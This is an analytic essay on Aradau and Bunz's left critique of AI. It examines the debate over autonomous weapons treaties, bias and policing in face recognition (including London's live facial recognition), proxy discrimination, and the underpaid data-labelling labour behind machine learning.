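# Claudia Aradau and Mercedes Bunz on left critiques of artificial intelligence

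## The essay and the scientists' letter it begins with

Left-wing critics of artificial intelligence (AI) ask who gains power from the technology and who does the work behind it. They draw on Marxist, feminist and anti-colonial thought, and they write mostly about existing harms, such as discriminatory data, police surveillance, badly paid labelling work and the energy that large models use. In *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, Claudia Aradau and Mercedes Bunz survey this criticism and try to work out what it achieves. Their essay was published in May 2022 in issue 2.12 of *Radical Philosophy*, a British journal of left-wing theory.

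Aradau and Bunz both work at King's College London. Aradau is a professor of international politics who studies security and borders, and has written with Tobias Blanke about the role of error in algorithmic surveillance. Bunz studies digital culture, particularly how machine learning turns meaning into something a computer can calculate. Their combined expertise helps explain why the essay moves between weapons, policing and how models are trained more easily than most writing of its kind.

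The essay has an introduction and three parts, headed "Power", "Labour" and "Another politics". "Power" covers criticism that starts from data, bias and surveillance, and "Labour" covers criticism that starts from the often hidden work of producing AI. The last part discusses VFRAME, a project whose members built software to find banned munitions in war footage. Aradau and Bunz connect the parts through questions they ask near the start. Is left criticism a much-needed correction of existing AI? Or should critics resist optimising AI further, since a system that works better may also oppress better? Does that amount to calling for abolition? And is a progressive kind of AI needed, or even possible?

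### Technology and technics

The vocabulary for these questions comes from Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, the group of Marxist social theorists that formed in Germany between the wars. Marcuse wrote that interests of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus". He therefore thought it too simple to reduce the politics of machines to ownership. Aradau and Bunz attribute that view to early readers of Marx, who believed a machine would lose its class character once its owners changed. Marcuse used *technology* to mean the whole social system that organises machines and people to serve the purposes of those who rule, and he called that system an apparatus of domination. He used *technics* to mean the tools and techniques themselves, which can serve repression or liberation.

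As technics, for example, a conveyor belt is a device that moves things from one place to another, and it can carry food parcels in a relief depot as readily as car parts. As technology, it belongs to a factory where managers set the pace, time each movement and pay accordingly. If the manufacturer puts the only speed control in the manager's office, the factory's purpose is built into the device, and whoever takes it over for the relief depot will have to rewire it first. Marcuse's two claims are therefore in tension, because the more seriously one takes the claim about construction, the fewer tools count as neutral. The essay relies on both claims. The hope it expresses for another kind of AI depends on how much a given system would have to be changed, which is hard to settle in general.

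The question is even harder with AI, because nobody writes the crucial part by hand. In older programs, programmers wrote out the rules. That worked badly for sentences and pictures, whose meaning is too ambiguous to list. A programmer can't write down every way a lorry can look from above, in shadow or half under a tree. With deep neural networks, programmers build a network of simple calculating nodes and run large amounts of data through it, and the rules come from statistical patterns in that data. When people have labelled the examples, as is common, the network outputs a label, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the network's numerical settings (its parameters) to reduce it, repeating this a very large number of times. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of science and technology whose definition Aradau and Bunz adopt, describes AI as a cover term for techniques of data analysis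 that rest on this repeated adjustment of parameters. She also warns against talking about AI as a single "thing".

An AI system's prejudice usually comes from its training examples, which people had to collect and label, so a critic usually can't trace it to a line of code. This is why the essay divides criticism into power and labour, and why so much of it concerns datasets. These systems can also go into use well before they are reliable. Aradau and Bunz mention the London police's use of facial recognition, and weapons that depend on picking out objects in live drone video.

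### The letter of November 2021

The essay begins with an open letter on weapons from more than 140 AI researchers, published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, on 1 November 2021. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP were then negotiating a coalition, and the signatories wanted the incoming government to push for an international treaty on autonomous weapons that target people. Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), in *New German "Traffic Light Coalition" Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, summarise the request as German leadership in regulating or banning such weapons where human control is not assured. All three writers were campaigning for a ban, so they had reason to report the request accurately.

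Aradau and Bunz single out a sentence in which the signatories wrote that few chemists or biologists want to make weapons out of their science, and that few AI researchers want to make them out of AI or see other people "tarnish their field". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) had used almost the same words. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*, told its subscribers that it had orchestrated the German letter too. The 2015 letter already argued for protecting the field's reputation, on the grounds that a public backlash could cut off AI's future benefits.

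Aradau and Bunz object that the comparison depends on distinctions that do not hold. The boundaries between productive and destructive uses, humans and machines, and science and the military have long been blurred. By singling out one kind of AI as dangerous, they argue, the signatories fed a public epistemology of fear, roughly a habit of learning about AI through what is frightening in it. The signatories' distinctions also hid others, between people whom societies treat as more and less human (here Aradau and Bunz cite the Caribbean theorist Sylvia Wynter) and between work that counts as productive and work that does not. Aradau and Bunz think left critics should disrupt the official distinctions to reveal these hidden ones.

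Aradau and Bunz give decent evidence that the line between science and the military is blurred. They cite the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would be hard to place on either side. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google. Its final report runs to more than 700 pages, mentions China 604 times, and describes patent counts in the language of an arms race. The commission also rejected a ban on autonomous weapons, as Gilgallon noted.

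Still, the objection works better against the letter's rhetoric than against its request. The 2015 Future of Life Institute letter does not cover cruise missiles, as well as drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, and it even states that AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. Its signatories wanted to draw a line where a machine rather than a person chooses whom to attack, not to separate science from the military. Such a line is possible even in a field where civilian and military uses are thoroughly mixed. Chemistry is one, which makes the comparison with chemists better than Aradau and Bunz allow. Some of the same compounds go into pesticides, plastics and poison gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits purposes, treating a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use.

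It does have a weak spot, which is verification. Inspectors can count drums of a precursor chemical, but a second appeal by AI and computing researchers argued that software can't be checked in the same way. The appeal, which the essay does not discuss, came out on the same day as the newspaper letter. Researchers at Oxford started it, and the computer scientists' magazine FIfF-Kommunikation printed it as *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), "Stop the arming of drones for the German armed forces". Its signatories argued that one software update could turn any modern remote-controlled armed drone into a fully autonomous weapon, and that no outsider could prove whether the update had happened. They therefore saw no use in a line between remote-controlled and autonomous drones. They concluded that Germany should not arm drones at all, since other countries can check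 whether a drone carries weapons.

This appeal starts from nearly the same premise as the essay and ends with a firmer prohibition than the one Aradau and Bunz criticise. It also includes much of what they found missing. The signatories wrote that algorithms often reinforce social injustice, that those killed by American drones have almost all been people of colour, and that the planned Franco-German-Spanish air combat system could cost up to 500 billion euros, twice the United Nations' estimate of the yearly cost of ending world hunger. If lines blur, one can give up on them or move them to where they can be enforced. The essay's opening pages make giving up on them look like the natural choice for the left, but it isn't obviously so.

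Aradau and Bunz never argue against a treaty. In the last paragraph of *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* they return to the German scientists and write that their own proposal "does not mean that we should stop debating AI-powered weapons". They ask that the debate include the underpaid and displaced people whose labour goes into such weapons. They do not discuss any AI statute, although the European Union's AI Act was already in draft, so the essay gives no direct guidance on such regulation.

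### From Berlin to Geneva

The signatories got a partial answer within the month, when the three parties wrote in their coalition agreement that "we reject lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control" and promised to push for the international rejection of such systems. Küchenmeister and colleagues were bitterly disappointed. During the campaign, Kevin Kühnert of the SPD and Katja Keul of the Greens had both committed to a ban binding under international law, but the agreement omitted the phrase "legally binding" and the diplomats' standard term "meaningful human control". Amnesty International UK viewed the agreement more favourably and listed Germany among the governments that had promised to act. At the time, 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument.

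The important word in the German sentence is "completely". In a 2022 paper for SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, Vanessa Vohs and Paula Köhler compared the definitions under discussion in Geneva, where a group of government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. Most states accepted the Red Cross definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. China wanted to count only systems that can change or expand their own mission. France, with German support, proposed to ban systems that do all of this and to regulate those that select and attack within limits set by humans. A drone that hunts for tanks on its own within a set area would be an autonomous weapon for the Red Cross, a partially autonomous and permissible one for France and Germany, and not an autonomous weapon for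 China.

American diplomats also preferred "human judgment" to "human control", because they want to control a weapon's effects and see no need for a person to control the weapon directly. The word "lethal" was disputed too, since non-lethal weapons can cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones. Germany had no national position, which SWP's researchers attributed partly to differences between its foreign and defence ministries and partly to a wish to wait for its allies.

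The latest deadline for the talks was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Germany, which the scientists had asked to lead, was not among them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations under way before the end of 2026. He and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

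They did not get it, because governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed the United States and, above all, Russia. Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking for the fourteenth year in a row.

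This vindicates Aradau and Bunz in a limited way. States with an interest in these weapons could interpret the definitions loosely, and a line that looks obvious in a newspaper letter was drawn in three or four different ways once governments had to write it down. But most countries did support work toward a treaty, and a consensus rule lets a single government block even a clear line. Russia's opposition shows what Russia wants, but it is little evidence about whether one can tell an autonomous weapon from a supervised one. The essay's deeper complaint is that such lines conceal the labour behind the weapons and the choice of whom to target, and a signed treaty would not have changed either.

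### The discourse of catastrophe

Aradau and Bunz see the letter as one example of a discourse that presents AI mainly as a disaster to come. Another is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control. They grant that such warnings spread a "much-needed distrust". But they argue that the warnings also play down human agency and the history of struggles over who counts as human, and always have the effect of "deterring any engagement in the present". Aradau and Bunz add that real AI developed undisturbed, "at least for a while", as critics focused on the catastrophe.

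That is a strong causal claim, and the essay's only evidence for it is the sequence of events, which is itself loose. A few lines later, Aradau and Bunz write that critics of existing AI "soon" caught up, which suggests they had not been deterred much.

The weapons campaign is also an awkward example, because the campaigners constantly talked about the present. Thomas Küchenmeister, their German spokesman, said in 2021 that autonomous weapons already existed and were increasingly in use. His co-author Mark Brakel overstated the evidence when he said the UN had confirmed their use in Libya in 2020. The signatories of the FIfF-Kommunikation appeal wrote more carefully that a drone had presumably attacked autonomously there, but that the UN could not be certain. The Gilgallon newsletter that reported on the German letter advertises fellowships for research on how AI could cause an existential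 catastrophe, but it also describes the same institute's staff taking part in workshops on a risk management framework at the US standards agency.

Aradau and Bunz might reply that this is the wrong kind of engagement. Later in the essay they object that catastrophe talk strengthens the professionals who get to guard the lines, and a well-funded institute organising a letter from professors fits that description rather well. But that objection is about who engages and on what terms, and it is more defensible than the claim that nobody engages.

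Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned participants considerably more than extinction did.

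These results count heavily against the idea that the discourse of catastrophe uses up the public's capacity for concern, but they are weaker evidence on the version of the argument that matters most to the essay. Worry expressed in a survey a few minutes after reading a headline is different from political engagement, and ten years of books, grants and television interviews might influence researchers, money or legislators in ways that no such experiment would detect. If there is a real effect, I would expect it to show in funding.

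People who take advanced AI seriously can fairly reply that the left has neglected it, and this essay is an example. Aradau and Bunz describe the AI that matters as "weak AI", applications that work so long as they stick to narrow and specific tasks. They address the prospect of anything more general only in a parenthesis, writing that AI lacks the generality of human intelligence "(some would say 'yet')". That view was common in early 2022, but it no longer describes the field. By late 2026 the leading systems are general-purpose models, and a single one writes software, does research mathematics and carries out long tasks on a computer without having been built for a particular job.

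Suchman's definition still fits the new models, which are made by repeatedly adjusting parameters on a great deal of data. The essay's division of labour holds up less well. Aradau and Bunz left general AI to those predicting catastrophe because they thought it was imaginary, and they reserved political economy for the systems that existed. Now that general systems are in everyday use, the questions Aradau and Bunz asked about narrow ones (who owns them, whose work went into them, whom they will be used against) also apply to the machines Bostrom worried about, and a left critic could always have asked them without contradicting Marcuse.

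## Face recognition and the critique of power

In the part of *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* on the critique of power, Aradau and Bunz explain how data leads to domination. They argue that companies and states collect data in societies that are already unequal, and that this inequality carries over into a model's training data. Women, people of colour and other minorities are often under-represented in the data because the people who gathered it or tested the system overlooked them. Training reduces a model's total error, so a model can do well overall and still fail on a group that makes up little of the data. Deleting race, gender or class from the data doesn't solve the problem, since postcode, education or particular expressions can stand in for them.

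This substitution is called proxy discrimination. As an invented example, suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, who were all equally likely to repay. Of the As, 400 live in the north of the city and 100 in the south; of the Bs, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. In both districts, loan officers approved 80% of the As and 40% of the Bs. The bank now deletes the group column and trains a model on these decisions. In the remaining data, 360 of the 500 northerners were approved (72%), against 240 of the 500 southerners (48%). If the model approves everyone from a district where most applicants were approved, it approves all the northerners and none of the southerners, which means 80% of the As and 20% of the Bs. The gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 60, though the training data didn't record anyone's group.

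Aradau and Bunz quote the media theorist Wendy Chun, who describes the mistake as "wrongly assuming that race-free equals racism-free". Deleting the column also has a practical drawback, because the bank can no longer work out the 80 and the 20. To check itself, it would have to keep the information it wanted to delete.

### Faces in the Wild, Gender Shades and Zoom

A photograph of a face has no postcode attached, so the argument about face recognition depends mostly on under-representation. Aradau and Bunz write that the activist and computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found the dataset "Faces in the Wild", long a benchmark for the field, to be 70% male and 80% white. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released the dataset, whose full name is Labeled Faces in the Wild, in 2007 with about 13,000 news photographs. The percentages come from Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan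 State University, who estimated in 2014 that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and Buolamwini later quoted their estimate. The essay rounds the figures loosely and credits them to the wrong person, though the more exact ones make its point slightly stronger.

The word "benchmark" matters more than the rounding, because developers used these photographs mainly to test and compare programs. An unbalanced test set hides failures rather than causing them. A program that got 1% of white faces and 10% of all others wrong (invented rates again) would score about 97.5% on a set that was 83.5% white, and its developers would have little reason to look further. The selection of photographs made this worse, because a photograph entered the collection only if an older program had detected the face in it. Faces that program missed could not lower any program's score.

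Their other example is a professor whose head disappeared whenever he used a virtual background on Zoom. His colleague Colin Madland posted about it on Twitter on 19 September 2020 (Aradau and Bunz give the right year in their text, but their footnote mistakenly says 2019). They write that the software used whiteness as its default for recognising a human, and cite the film scholar Richard Dyer, who wrote that engineers had developed photographic media "with white people in mind". This explanation is plausible, and Madland had already suggested a plain background and good lighting, which makes the most innocent alternatives less likely. But Zoom does not appear to have published a cause, and one man's video calls are not a test of the software. Replacing a background is also a different task from face recognition, because the software only has to separate a person from the background, not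 identify them.

*Gender Shades* (2018), which Buolamwini wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, offered much better evidence, but Aradau and Bunz do not cite it. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded them by skin tone, and ran them through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

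Those numbers are now out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test within about a year of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. The gap has also narrowed in identification, but unevenly. When the US standards agency NIST tested matching programs in 2019, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others, while a few of the most accurate showed hardly any difference. So "face recognition fails on Black people" is no longer true of the technology in general. Whether it is true of a particular system depends on the program and, as the London case shows, on the settings its operators choose.

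### The optimisation dilemma

Aradau and Bunz doubt that fixing the errors in face recognition would be a clear gain, and they draw on the sociologist Simone Browne to explain why. In *Dark Matters* (2015), Browne argues that biometric technology takes whiteness as its prototype and so makes Black people invisible, while surveillance has long made them hypervisible, meaning that authorities watch them far more closely than others. Black people can therefore be missing from a training set but over-represented on a police list. One of Browne's historical examples of such surveillance is the lantern laws of eighteenth-century New York, which required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them.

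Gebru had particular reason to notice the problem, having co-written the study that pushed companies into correcting their software. Gebru then co-led Google's team on ethical AI, and left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. (Gebru says Google fired her, and Google called it a resignation.) A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and, in a television interview, reflected on the tension between addressing bias in a system and criticising the system itself. Aradau and Bunz add that a technology without racial bias would still be a technology of power. One can set out the resulting optimisation dilemma as an argument:

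1. Critics show that a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Black people, and its makers correct it.
2. The corrected system identifies Black people more reliably.
3. Police and border agencies use such systems disproportionately against Black people.
4. The correction therefore gives those agencies more power over the people it was supposed to help.

Critics who refuse to ask for the correction, however, leave people to suffer the errors.

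The theorist Ramon Amaro also objects that widening what machines can perceive reinforces "the presupposition that coherence and detectability are necessary components of human-techno relations". This objection would apply even if no police force ever bought the software. Adding photographs of darker-skinned women makes a program like those in *Gender Shades* better at assigning such women to "female", but the program still puts everybody in one of two categories. The correction confirms which features count as a woman's face. The objection is strong against software that classifies people by gender, race or emotion. It has less force against software that only estimates whether two photographs show the same person, which needs no such categories. The category that matters there is the list of people the police are looking for.

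The dilemma's weakest step concerns reliability, because a face recognition system can fail in two ways. It can miss someone on the list, or it can match someone who isn't. Reducing misses does give the police more power over the people they seek, but reducing false matches means officers stop fewer innocent people. If most of the people wrongly stopped are Black, Black people gain most. Zoom's software failed by missing a face. The worry about hypervisibility makes sense as a reply to demands that software stop missing Black faces, but much less sense as a reply to someone the police have stopped by mistake.

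People misidentified by face recognition have a claim to correction now, whatever the long-run effects on policing. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past police cameras near London Bridge in February 2024, and the software matched him to his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. According to South East Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. It would be strange to tell him that a more accurate camera would have been a defeat for the left, but he didn't ask for one. He called the technology "stop and search on steroids" and said that it "needs to be stopped". More varied training data might not have prevented a mix-up between brothers, but the officers could have resolved it quickly by believing his documents.

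The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that proving a system biased leads people to use it less. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. The protests were the immediate cause, but critics had spent two years documenting errors in these companies' products, and some of those critics were also calling for moratoriums.

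Aradau and Bunz add that the critics are themselves entangled, because the institutes they lead "depend on research funders, donors and universities". They offer no figures, but Earl (2021), in *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, gives some for a related case, Howard University in Washington, one of the historically Black universities that train many of America's Black computer scientists. Of roughly $15 million that Howard won for computing research in 2020, half came from the Department of Defense for biometrics and cyber defence, and about 1% went to research on online abuse of Black people. These figures are evidence of which research gets funded, but they don't show that any funder changed a researcher's conclusions. Earl wants to abolish oppressive uses of AI but still considers audits of algorithms useful, so correction and abolition can be compatible.

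### Police cameras in London

Aradau and Bunz mention the Metropolitan Police's face recognition in passing, and the Met has since published enough about it to allow a test. Its cameras film passers-by from a van or a lamppost. Software converts each face into numbers, compares it with the faces on a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and officers made 962 arrests. The software gave false alerts for ten people. Officers left four of them alone and spoke to the other six for under five minutes.

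The false alert rate has improved greatly, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025 according to South East Londoner, evidently as a share of all alerts. The 2020 figure may come from very few cases, since seven wrong alerts out of eight would produce it. The Met prefers to quote 0.0003%, which is false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. Even a poor system would look good on that measure, because nearly everyone walks past without setting off an alert.

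Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant". Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in eighteen, which is just short of the usual standard for significance. If the share were 13.5%, as in London's population at the 2021 census, it would happen about four times in a million. Police vans go to particular places, so the share may well be above the city's average, but it would have to be close to half for the Met to be right on this simple test.

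Even a real imbalance wouldn't prove that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. A false alert occurs when an innocent passer-by looks like someone on the watchlist, so if the list contains many Black people, Black passers-by have more chances to resemble somebody on it. Separating the two explanations would require error rates by group, which live use can't provide because the system immediately deletes the data of everyone it doesn't match. Deleting the data protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to check, as deleting the column did at the bank.

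Controlled tests avoid this problem. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's live system in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds Black people set off significantly more false alerts. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's results for a different program, which police across the country use to search the national database of custody photographs. At a low setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

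What happened next doesn't fit the dilemma well, because correcting the bias would have reduced some of the police's power, and they resisted it. The *Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold on the national database to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision because forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

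### Did accuracy justify wider use?

The Metropolitan Police did use accuracy as an argument. Its press release of 31 October 2025 with the 0.0003% figure, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, calls the technology "both effective and accurate" and ends by announcing more deployments each week. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, called it "highly accurate" again after a court victory in April 2026. But Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met, attributed the growth in deployments to "proven impact and success", measured in offenders caught. The Met had also deployed the cameras in 2020, when most alerts were wrong. Accuracy seems to have removed an objection to wider use more than it supplied the motive, and the Met would probably have deployed the software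 even if it had remained inaccurate.

The law offers a closer parallel to what Aradau and Bunz feared. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because their policy had no clear criteria for whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras. The Met wrote such criteria into a new policy in September 2024. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy and lost on 21 April 2026. In their summary, the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges described its safeguards as materially different from those criticised in the Welsh case. So the police had learned from a successful legal complaint what to repair, and the repaired policy survived. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*,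 writes that the judgment has already strengthened arguments for wider use, though it left much undecided. The claimants had not asked whether the scanning was necessary or proportionate, and had brought no separate discrimination claim. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

Postcode also matters again under the repaired policy. As Page explains, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each using three years of crime data, and designates those in the top quarter of a local command area as hotspots where it may use the cameras. Recorded crime depends partly on where the police have looked. If Black Londoners are more likely to live in or pass through the designated hexagons, the cameras will scan them more often, even with software that is equally accurate for everyone. The judges were not persuaded on the evidence before them that discrimination made the policy unlawful. They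 had refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness because the reports did not bear on the legal question.

Police use of live facial recognition has spread faster than legislation. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met then planned fixed cameras for the West End, with Oxford Street to follow in December 2026, and in November 100 officers began testing handheld scanners. In July a House of Lords committee had asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why the government had allowed fixed cameras before passing a law. She answered that a legal basis already existed, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. On 4 November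 the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The next day, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live face recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement. This use is a clear case of the dilemma. Better accuracy would protect travellers whom the software might otherwise mistake for someone else, but it wouldn't help people who are on the list, because a correct match is what harms them. Anyone who thinks these people should be left alone has to object to the list itself.

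## Data work, tech-worker protest and the critique of labour

Before a model can learn to recognise faces or lorries, people usually have to mark them in thousands of pictures. In the "Labour" section of *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, Aradau and Bunz discuss these workers. They start from a slogan that IBM used at a London trade fair in 2019, that AI "takes the machine out of the human", meaning that software will do the repetitive work and leave people the creative part. Aradau and Bunz answer that much of the repetitive work has moved out of customers' sight. Dispersed workers, mostly in poorer countries, do it as microwork, small online tasks that often pay a few cents each.

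The argument comes from Marx, who wrote that to understand exploitation one must leave the market and enter the "hidden abode of production". Qin and Cheon (2026) explain the reasoning in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*. In the market, a worker sells the capacity to work for a wage, which looks like a fair exchange. In the workplace, the employer gets more value from that capacity than the wage paid for it, and Marxists call the difference surplus value. Even a well-paid engineer can be exploited in this sense. Aradau and Bunz write mostly about "underpaid" labour, which is a different complaint because higher pay would resolve it.

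### From aerial photograph to training set

*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes the work behind a dataset of 4,500 aerial images in which people have marked the shadows. Such data helps programs estimate, for example, how much sun reaches a roof. An image of Phoenix begins as a photograph taken for the US Department of Agriculture, which pays contractors to fly over the country. Researchers at Purdue University, whose pay doesn't depend on the number of images, use code to pick a random spot in the city and cut out a 384-by-384-pixel square. One of seven trained annotators in India then outlines every shadow and assigns it one of six labels. The annotator earns 20 rupees, a little over 20 US cents, if the image is accepted. A second review pays another 20 rupees.

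After the first batches, the researchers trained an interim model on the finished labels, and annotators then corrected its outlines instead of drawing their own. Every batch of 100 images included five with known answers, which showed whether an annotator's standards were slipping. At the end, the researchers compared earlier labels with a final model's predictions and sent the disagreements back for a decision. For each city and resolution, they used 450 of 750 squares for training and the rest for validation and testing.

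At 20 rupees each, the first payment on all 4,500 images comes to 90,000 rupees, roughly $1,000. The annotator is paid only for accepted images, so the time spent on a rejected one is unpaid. Marx noticed the same thing about piece wages in Victorian factories, where employers needed fewer supervisors because the form of pay enforced quality.

Other projects pay by the hour. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), researchers bought 5,000 hours of labelling from an Indian provider at €4.50 an hour per annotator, which they considered competitive locally. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on Meta's model for finding objects in pictures, reports that the labelling vendor set the hourly wage, while Meta's researchers met the vendor every week, checked its annotators' work and kept adding odd cases to the instructions. Harry Braverman, who revived Marx's analysis of the workplace in the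 1970s, called this kind of arrangement the separation of conception from execution.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) attributes most of the labour behind AI to underpaid workers on platforms. Many of them work without a vendor, find tasks through sites such as Microworkers, Appen and Clickworker, and count as independent providers.

Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora offer an explanation of why customers rarely hear about these workers. In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) they argue that machines sold as tireless helpers take over a role that enslaved, colonised and domestic workers once filled, doing the degraded work that lets somebody else feel free and creative. Such a "surrogate" appeals to buyers as a servant who isn't a person, so its makers have reason to keep the people behind it out of sight. Aradau and Bunz add that surrogates intensify repetitive labour rather than replace it. The Phoenix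 image only partly supports this, because the interim model did take over some of the drawing, though correcting a machine's outlines is hardly less repetitive. In their review *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin (2022) note that people sometimes keep such jobs because they are better or cheaper than machines, even where automation is possible. If so, the hidden work may disappear when it becomes more expensive or the machines become cheaper.

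Much of the essay's account of microwork comes from Phil Jones's *Work Without the Worker* (2021). Jones writes that "the magic of machine learning is the grind of data labelling". He sees microwork as a symptom of a world economy that produces too few proper jobs, and he doubts that it will lead people to better ones.

### The planetary labour market and refugees

Microwork is hard to improve from inside one country because clients can move it to another, as the geographers Mark Graham and Mohammad Amir Anwar argued in 2019. A car factory has to hire people who can get to it, but an image file can be sent to anyone with an internet connection. Labellers in Nairobi therefore compete with labellers in Manila and Caracas, and may lose work if they win a higher rate. Graham and Anwar call this a planetary labour market.

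Online workers compete across countries, but their pay has not converged. Rappler, citing the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, reported that half of online workers earned less than $2 an hour and that those in developing countries earned 60% less than those in developed ones. The gap is wider than one would expect in a single open market. Clients can hire from almost anywhere in the world, but workers can take only the jobs that a platform shows them and can pay them for.

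Many of those jobs are closed to refugees. Aradau and Bunz rely here on the ILO's *Digital refugee livelihoods and decent work* (2021), from which they take an estimate that 17% of workers on online platforms are migrants. BusinessDay gives 17% as the share of freelance work done by migrants in developing regions, and says migrants make up about 4.9% of the global workforce. Nobody has a worldwide count, and the share varies by region. In an ILO survey of online platform workers in Latin America and the Caribbean, 8% called themselves migrants, according to eTrade for all. None of these figures measures refugees, who are a small part of all migrants and face obstacles that most others do not.

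In *Towards decent work for young refugees and host communities*, Hackl (2021) draws on 46 interviews to describe these obstacles in Kenya, Uganda and Egypt. Refugees there already label images for driverless cars, write code and translate. But workers often need identity documents to register, which refugees tend to lack, and some platforms exclude whole nationalities. Workers also need a bank account or a payment service to collect their money. Aradau and Bunz report that PayPal does not operate in some countries, and that sanctions block payments to people of certain nationalities. In Bangladesh, people need official identification and biometric data to buy a SIM card, so Rohingya refugees have to get SIM cards on the informal market.

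Many refugees would like access to the work that critics denounce as exploitative, which is awkward for the critique. Self-employment deprives refugees of a minimum wage and sick pay, but Hackl points out that it can also give them a legal grey zone to work in when labour law would otherwise keep them out. If Kenya made every data labeller a registered employee, it might help its own citizens but shut out Somali refugees living there, unless it also gave the refugees papers. Hackl recommends strong intermediaries, such as a cooperative that bargains over prices for its members. Bissinger (2024), in *Emerging practices to improve access to and working conditions on digital labour*, describes a Kenyan example, I-Workers, which organises online workers to negotiate collectively.

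### Google's engineers and Google's labellers

Aradau and Bunz contrast these workers with employees of large technology companies, whose protests were widely reported. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel an army contract for augmented-reality headsets. The #NoTechForICE campaign went further and opposed the use of technology in detention, deportation and policing as well as in war. It fits the contrast less well because Mijente, a Latino activist organisation, led it and technology workers joined.

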